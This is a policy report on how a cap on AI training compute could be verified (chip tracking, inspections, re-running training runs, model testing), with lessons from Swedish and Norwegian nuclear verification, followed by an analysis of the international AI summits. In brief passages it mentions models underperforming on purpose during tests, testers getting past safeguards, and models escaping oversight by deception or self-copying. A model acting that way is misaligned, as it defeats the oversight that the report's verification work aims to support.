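A less invasive method, which the same paper rates as novel, is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers away. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else.

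Finding chips that a government hides is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape notice. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. One program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

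That is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that disguised its site might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Even 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a month, so satellites alone couldn't verify compliance with a cap at that level.

Finding hidden chips takes people who can read satellite images, study electricity records, run informants and recognize a tampered chip, and training a model teaches almost none of these skills. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as caps fall, so a national program helps least with the part most likely to fail.

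### Telling training from other uses

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know whether anybody is training a large model on them. An agreement would normally allow inference, which means running a finished model for users. Electricity use alone can't show which is happening, because climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Software can identify training quite accurately when a cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise. Scher and Thiergart think a cheater could make training look like inference by running it about 20% slower, which a government could easily tolerate.

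One of their preferred methods limits the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside. This would hinder training across pods more than running a finished model, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters, while chips running a finished model mostly send out text.

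Suppose a pod may send out at most 0.4 megabytes a second, enough for about 100,000 tokens. The corrections to a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 140 gigabytes. Sending them once would take about four days, and a training run needs thousands of these exchanges. Inspectors could enforce the limit with networking equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. But researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, and if they cut the traffic 1,000-fold, each exchange would take about six minutes.

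Other methods are still being researched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster so that inspectors can compare it with the operator's account. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with cheats who do forbidden research on small secret clusters and then use large, monitored ones for training. To catch them, inspectors would have to review declared training runs for new methods and check the training data.

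Experience training models helps a country verify an agreement, because an engineer who has run a training job across thousands of chips knows which parts of it a cheater could slow down, split up or mislabel.

### Confirming a declared training run

A developer might admit to a training run but say that it stayed below the cap. To prove this, the developer would record the settings and data and save regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of training between snapshots on other machines and compare the results.

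Suppose the developer has invented 10% of the record. Each stretch that the inspectors repeat has a 90% chance of being genuine, so the chance of catching the developer after k stretches is

1 − 0.9^k

which is about 90% for 22 stretches and 99% for 44. Inspectors would therefore need far less computing power than the original run used.

A genuine record doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Suppose 10,000 chips can perform about 10^25 operations in a month. If inspectors can account for only 90% of the chips' time, the other 10% is enough to break a cap of 10^24. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who didn't know about this practice might accuse an honest developer, and a dishonest developer could use it as an excuse for undeclared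 operations.

People in a national program learn to recognize such things. They also learn that a repeated training run rarely matches the original exactly, because thousands of chips don't always add up numbers in the same order. However, engineers who have only trained a model well below the frontier may not recognize the leading laboratories' newest methods.

Repeating the run would also require a data center that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code. Building one takes security engineers rather than people who train models. Scher and Thiergart think the whole method is one to five years away.

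### Testing models and talking to people

If an agreement limited what models can do, inspectors would have to test them. They would first need proof that the model they were testing was the one in use. Secure hardware could compute a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and again during use, and inspectors could compare the two. Scher and Thiergart consider this nearly solved in theory, but doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a capable government. Test results can also mislead, because a developer can make its model underperform on purpose, and a model might do so on its own.

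Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviewing AI researchers on neutral ground, guaranteeing their safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use the same methods to enforce its limits on research, which can leave few physical traces. Interviewers must know enough about AI to notice an implausible answer, but they must also speak the researchers' languages, be patient and be able to make a credible promise of protection.

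| What inspectors check | Could they do it now? | Main knowledge | Does training a national model teach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Yes, with physical access | Chip engineering, security | A little |
| Hidden chips | Mostly, above about 10,000 chips if nobody disguises the site | Satellite images, power grids, intelligence | No |
| What the chips are doing | Partly, by limiting connections | Large training jobs, networking | Yes |
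| A declared training run | Not yet against a hostile government | Large training jobs, secure computing | The first, but not the second |
| The finished model | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Model evaluation | Partly |
| What staff know | Yes, if governments allow it | Interviewing, witness protection, some AI | A little |

### How much did Sweden's bomb research help?

Sweden once studied how to build a nuclear bomb, and it later led the scientists who designed the seismic monitoring for the nuclear test ban. It looks like a good example of a country learning to verify a technology by developing it.

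*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001) uses declassified files to reconstruct Sweden's nuclear weapons research. The defense research institute, FOA, began in 1945 and mainly studied protection against nuclear attack, but also how Sweden might make a bomb. Jonter concludes that by 1955 Sweden could begin concrete preparations for a bomb. In 1958 parliament allowed only research on protection, and FOA went beyond that limit at least a couple of times. The weapons plans ended when Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

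FOA also studied how to detect other countries' nuclear explosions. An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake, but it pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault. The military wanted to know about foreign tests in peacetime and nuclear attacks in war, according to the Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 49 år 1968* (1968), a bill that asked parliament to fund a seismic station near Hagfors. Seismologists at Uppsala did some of the research for FOA.

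The station had a diplomatic purpose. In October 1963 Sweden's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that small nations could help verify disarmament, for example by sharing seismic data openly. FOA then designed the station at the government's request. In the bill, Defense Minister Sven Andersson wrote that this research was no concern of the military. He kept its cost, about 2.3 million kronor, outside the military budget because it would let Sweden contribute independently to the Geneva talks on verifying a test ban. According to Olsson's *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, Disarmament Minister Alva Myrdal took part in the opening in 1969.

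In March 1976 Sweden gave the Geneva disarmament conference a paper on jointly monitoring a test ban, and in July the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The group began before the political negotiations and, according to *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, worked for 20 years. Ola Dahlman of FOA chaired it from 1982 to 1996, according to CTBTO's *New book on CTBT*. The group ran three worldwide trials of exchanging and processing seismic data, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the test ban's monitoring system grew out of these trials.

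The bomb research probably helped by giving FOA money, staff and a reason to study nuclear explosions. But Bergenäs lists five parts of the bomb program, from basic research and plutonium production to testing and assembling weapons, and seismology isn't among them. Dahlman worked at FOA mainly on verifying a test ban, according to a short author biography, Lesehits' *Ola Dahlman*. Some weapons scientists may have moved into detection, but most of the skill seems to have come from monitoring other countries' nuclear tests.

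Norway supports this reading because it became almost as important to the group without a bomb program. In 1968 the United States agreed to pay for a seismic array in southeastern Norway, where the geology was good for detecting Soviet tests. The array had 22 clusters of instruments spread over 110 kilometers (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). After the Cold War, its records turned out to include every test in the American and Soviet files, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute. Frode Ringdal, a NORSAR scientist, was the expert group's scientific secretary for all 20 years.

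The nearest AI equivalent to the Norwegian array would be a laboratory in a third country, with chips from the United States and China, where one team tried to hide training runs and another tried to detect them. It would probably teach more about verification than a national chatbot and cost less than a frontier model. It would also remain useful if an AI treaty copied the test ban, which leaves each member to decide whether a suspicious event was a violation. Ringdal and colleagues conclude that members must therefore keep their own experts.

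### What Norway couldn't see

In early 2007, Norwegian and British experts began to work out how a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country was dismantling its weapons. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to share weapons knowledge with Norway, the partners kept real warheads, real weapon plants and secret design data out of the project.

Norway and the United Kingdom also swapped roles for an exercise in Norway, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). Norwegians played Torland, which had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

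The inspectors handed over their phones and watches and took notes in numbered pads, which the hosts read afterwards. Torland's staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched, and covers hid sensitive equipment. To check a sealed container, they used a radiation detector attached to a simple electronic box, which showed a green light if the container held the declared material and a red one if it didn't, then deleted the data. The two countries had designed the box together from ordinary parts, so each could check it for tampering.

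The exercise also showed how easily small things go wrong. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Still, the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object from start to finish, but they couldn't confirm that it had been an Odin bomb in the first place. The partners called this the "initialization problem".

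A real Norwegian inspector would know even less. In a 2010 report, FFI, Norway's defense research establishment, expects that such an inspector would not get access to the warhead, its drawings or exact weights. The host would also keep the amount and composition of the nuclear material secret and heavily censor any documents. To get around some of these limits, FFI suggests that inspectors could confirm that enough weapons-grade material for one bomb had left the stockpile, whether or not the object was a working weapon.

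The partners concluded that a country without nuclear weapons could help track a warhead through dismantlement, but they were unsure what it could do about the initialization problem. FFI thought Norway could contribute without detailed knowledge of how the weapons work. Twelve countries without nuclear weapons attended a workshop on the project in 2011, according to the UK-Norway Initiative.

AI verification divides in a similar way. Inspectors can track chips with seals, cameras and serial numbers without any experience of training models, but they need that experience to judge whether a developer's record describes a real training run. A version of the red and green lights could also work, because the data center that repeats part of a training run could report only whether the results matched.

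### Britain tests models that it doesn't build

The British government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Britain has no national frontier model, but the institute tests American developers' models, sometimes before release. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, a month later, OpenAI's o1. The upgraded Claude model solved 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, against 29% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Testers also got around its safeguards.

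So a government can learn to evaluate models without training one. It's less clear that it could do so without a private AI industry nearby. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and at London-based Google DeepMind. The companies also cooperated with these tests, whereas a treaty inspector might face a government trying to hide what its model could do.

Joint testing gives more evidence, because countries with and without national programs have worked side by side. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It had run three exercises by July 2025:

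- The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and whether it invented facts when summarizing a text. Small differences in how testers ran the same test could change the score.
- Singapore led a test of two models, one of them France's Mistral Large, in ten languages including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of AI graders compared with human reviewers.
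- In the last exercise, participants tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. They concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were still immature.

Canada, France, Japan and South Korea took part in the testing exercises, and all four have trained models using more than 10^24 operations. But Singapore and Britain led most of the work, and neither has a national model of that size. Kenya could help judge answers in Swahili without a large model of its own. The exercises don't show who would be good at detecting cheating, since nobody was trying to deceive the testers, and China wasn't a member of the network.

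### An inspector with secrets of its own

A country with its own AI lab may learn how to check others, but it may also acquire secrets to protect. Checking a declared training run by repeating it requires access to the code, and Scher and Thiergart expect that in a tense race governments might guard model code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. A government that has spent billions on its own model could ask for weaker inspections to protect it.

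Other parties might also distrust inspectors from a country that builds its own models. Norway had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so its inspectors had no use for a warhead design at home. No similar promise stops France from using better training methods. If an engineer from Mistral inspected Anthropic's code, Anthropic would reasonably worry that the engineer would take what they learned back to Mistral. Engineers from a country without a program could leak secrets too, but they would have fewer colleagues able to use them.

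A country can remain under suspicion after its weapons program ends. In 1985, 17 years after Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its government had to deny that it had nuclear weapons and began to investigate claims of secret research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sweden Launches Probe of Nuclear Weapons Report*. The research institute confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972, but said they were tests of how conventional explosives affected the metal. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate later commissioned Jonter's history partly to show the IAEA that the weapons work had ended. But the old program didn't stop Swedes from chairing the expert group.

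Having secrets can also make a country better at designing inspections. The British and Norwegian teams found that playing the other side helped them understand its worries. Similarly, a government that has protected its own model knows which requests a developer would refuse, and may be able to tell when a refusal is just an excuse.

How much a national program helps with verification depends on where the cap on training compute is set. Under a cap of 10^26 operations, inspectors would have little reason to visit most national programs, so those countries could lend engineers without opening their own laboratories. Under MIRI's much lower limits, nearly every country with a program would have to admit inspectors as well as supply them. Switzerland would find that easier than France, because the engineers behind its openly documented Apertus model have useful experience and few secrets to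 protect.

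## Do AI summits hosted by countries with national AI companies help or hinder agreement?

The host of a summit chooses its theme, invites the guests and usually writes the first draft of the declaration. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main series of international AI summits since 2023. All four have AI industries they would like to promote, and a host that promotes its own companies may prefer not to dwell on the dangers of their products. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) found that references to AI safety in the declarations did fall, from 15 at the first summit to 14, then 6, then none.

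Counting words is a crude measure, since governments can repeat "safety" 15 times without promising anything. None of the four declarations is binding.

### The series so far

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with a little over 150 officials, executives and academics, according to the Atlantic Council. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. In a smaller session without China, attended by companies including Mistral, ten of those countries and the EU accepted that governments should make sure models are tested before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

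That week Britain tripled its budget for public AI supercomputers to £300 million. Ministers presented the machines mainly as a way for researchers to check the safety of advanced models (UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*).

The second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted together in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promise of the series. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Their examples were a model that could help make chemical or biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Sixteen companies separately promised to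 set such thresholds for their own models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

| Summit | Who signed | Promise on safety | Host's announcements for its own industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Study severe risks together; a smaller group backed testing of new models | £300 million for public supercomputers |
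| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; not China | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | 26 trillion won (about $19 billion) for chipmakers, the day after |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the United States or Britain | General support for safe and trustworthy AI | €109 billion of investment, mostly private |
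| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund, including the United States, China and Russia | None; support for voluntary measures led by industry | New Indian models and over $200 billion of investment pledges |
| Geneva, first half of 2027 | Not yet held | Switzerland wants to focus on international law | Not yet held |

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and added subjects such as jobs, culture and the environment. A few days before the summit, the United Arab Emirates agreed to pay for a data center campus in France with up to a gigawatt of capacity (Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France*, 2025). President Macron then announced €109 billion of AI investment, most of it for data centers (SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem*, 2025). The Emirati campus accounted for €30 billion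 to €50 billion of the total, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised another €20 billion (Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*).

Mistral released a new version of its chatbot, Le Chat, at about the same time, and said it was building its own computing cluster for training. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, promised €10 billion for AI start-ups. The newsletter writers O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand described the summit as "a giant gusher of cash". Von der Leyen used the summit to launch InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for the gigafactories (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025).

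The thresholds that governments planned in Seoul didn't appear in the Paris statement, which covers only civil uses of AI. Independent scientists did finish, on time, the international report on AI safety that the ministers in Seoul had also wanted before Paris.

Neither the United States nor Britain explained at first why it hadn't signed the declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and criticized European regulation. Britain complained that the declaration was unclear about global governance and didn't go far enough on national security. France would have struggled to write a text that satisfied both governments. But Britain endorsed a weaker text in New Delhi a year later, so it probably had other reasons for not signing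 in Paris.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. About 600,000 people attended, and more than 300 exhibitors had stands.

Three Indian developers supported by the government's IndiaAI Mission launched models there. Sarvam AI presented Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, both trained entirely in India. BharatGen presented Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model developed with Nvidia (ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026)). Gnani.ai presented Vachana, a set of voice tools. Together the systems support 22 Indian languages, according to Kanchwala's *AI Summit 2026* (2026).

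The Indian government had given Sarvam money and computing time worth 246.72 crore rupees, roughly $27 million. On 21 February, the day the summit declaration came out, the government published a profile, *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), that praised the company for reducing India's reliance on foreign AI. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged far more, $110 billion and $100 billion over several years, largely for data centers.

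India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the summit's final declaration, which doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk" and uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, the governments recognize the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. Initially 86 countries joined, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), and four more joined later.

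The passage on security was already final when EU officials circulated a revised draft on 10 February (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)), so the excitement over the new models that week can't have changed it. The draft doesn't show who asked for what, but two names changed. India's working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and it proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools. In the declaration these became "Secure and Trusted AI" and the "Trusted AI Commons". If India's group was comfortable with the word "safety", another government may have objected to it.

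The United States is the obvious candidate for having pushed to remove the word "safety" from the summit's declaration. It had dropped the word from the name of its own AI institute in June 2025, and it told the summit that it strongly opposed any global governance of AI. This evidence is circumstantial, and Indian officials could have dropped the word themselves to get more signatures.

Companies made separate promises in New Delhi, as they had in Seoul. Thirteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam, agreed to publish anonymous data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities. People discussed those capabilities at the summit, for example at a session with the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026)), but that session was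 separate from the declaration.

### Did national champions push safety off the agenda?

The Seoul summit doesn't fit this theory well. South Korea has Samsung, Naver and several other AI developers, and was about to give its chipmakers a very large subsidy, yet ministers made their most specific safety promise at that summit. Several national champions, including Mistral, Cohere, Naver and the Emirati developer of Falcon, also signed the company commitments. Britain's role may also explain the outcome, though, because it co-hosted the summit and had started the series to discuss safety.

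The best evidence that a national AI company can weaken its government's position comes from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023, about two weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the rules. The EU adopted binding duties anyway, with the strictest for models trained on more than 10^25 operations. A government can therefore sign a warning about catastrophic harm and, in the same month, resist a law that would burden its own company. The summit declarations never included such burdensome demands, so the hosts had little reason to protect their companies from them.

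Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. The change of government explains why the United States didn't sign the Paris statement, and perhaps the vocabulary in New Delhi. It doesn't explain the Paris summit's wider themes, because France had chosen them during 2024, before the American election.

Inviting more participants also changes what a summit focuses on. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the process, and neither country used it to launch a national model.

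Governments as a whole ranked capacity-building ahead of safety even when the host had no national AI company to promote. The ranking doesn't show which governments wanted what, and a government that puts capacity-building first may still care about safety. But it is what one would expect from countries with no frontier developers to regulate and too few chips for their universities. The more of these countries a host invites, the more the summit's text will be about access to AI, whoever the host is.

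Hosts also want many countries to sign, which tends to weaken the text. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Iran and Israel. Governments that disagree about so much could sign the same text partly because it requires almost nothing of them.

National AI companies probably did more to make the summits resemble trade fairs than to shape the wording of the declarations. They may still have hindered agreement somewhat, because leaders who spend a summit announcing data centers have less time to discuss risk thresholds. Comparing four summits can't separate the companies' effect from other causes, since the guest list grew and American policy changed in the same years.

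### What new hosts bring to the talks

The more favorable view is that hosting makes a country with its own AI industry more committed to the process. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own in New Delhi, where it got the United States and Britain to sign again and brought in Russia, which had not signed at Bletchley. Singh and colleagues see the result as proof that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology meeting. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) also credits India with leadership, but leaves the task of turning the principles into enforceable standards to the UN talks.

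The summit series has widened since Bletchley. Of the 28 countries there, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and 64 others joined them. This is a gain if rules on AI need broad consent, but it matters less for a compute cap. The six middle powers known to have trained a model above 10^24 operations were all at Bletchley, as was the Netherlands, home of ASML. Apart from Russia, few of the newcomers could soon defeat a cap by refusing it.

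The next two summits will provide a slightly better test. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Switzerland's best-known model, Apertus, comes from public universities, while the Emirates have state-backed AI developers and a growing data center business. The same American administration should be in office for both summits, as it was for New Delhi. If safety returns to the text in 2027 and disappears again in 2028, the suspicion that a host's national AI companies influence the text will look much stronger. If safety is missing from both texts, American policy or the longer guest list would be the likelier explanation.

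Swiss President Guy Parmelin wants the Geneva meeting to work toward commonly accepted rules, and has urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers don't control AI (BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could open talks on a shared institution, modeled on CERN, to audit AI models independently. Few governments can afford to test frontier models themselves. Such an institution could also serve countries that agree to a cap.

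### Do competing forums slow agreement?

The summits are no longer the only place where many governments discuss AI. Over about six weeks in summer 2026, leaders or officials met at the G7 summit in Evian, the UN Global Dialogue, a separate UN summit on beneficial uses of AI, and China's annual AI conference in Shanghai.

All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue, but they can't negotiate a treaty in it. The General Assembly set it up as a place to exchange views and gave it no new money from the regular budget, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion thought the Dialogue gave developing countries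 their first real chance to influence global AI rules, while others found it abstract.

China is building a more permanent institution than a summit. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Chinese officials offer to help members develop their own AI, so the organization could lead to more national programs. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the organization had more to do with appearances than with clear commitments.

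Camelli and de Mooij think that having so many separate AI governance efforts holds back cooperation. They cite a count of 2,220 initiatives worldwide, while 118 countries belong to none of the main international ones. In their view, governments made progress on climate change, migration and pandemics only after they combined scattered efforts into a single framework. They want the Global Dialogue to prepare one for AI, with a common system for testing frontier models as its first annex. However, the number of initiatives doesn't show how many rival negotiations there are, and nobody is negotiating a compute cap in any of these forums.

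The growing number of forums didn't stop the United States and China from starting their own AI dialogue in September 2026, and those talks matter most for a cap on frontier AI. That July, the participants at Brookings had doubted that the UN could achieve much in the autumn unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that governments keep the final say even in forums that include companies and campaigners. Closing a forum wouldn't make a reluctant government more willing to accept limits.

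The forums could hinder agreement more if each superpower gathered its own group. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply chain partnership, and China leads the new organization in Shanghai. If the two governments agreed on a cap and wanted other countries to join, neither group would be a neutral place to do it. Both sides would find the UN or the summit series easier to accept, which is a reason to keep those forums going even when their declarations are weak.

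A second forum can also rescue an agreement, as the General Assembly did for the nuclear test ban in 1996. But extra forums take up diplomats' time. Geneva's AI summit and the UN session in New York both fall in the first half of 2027, and small foreign ministries will have to prepare for both.
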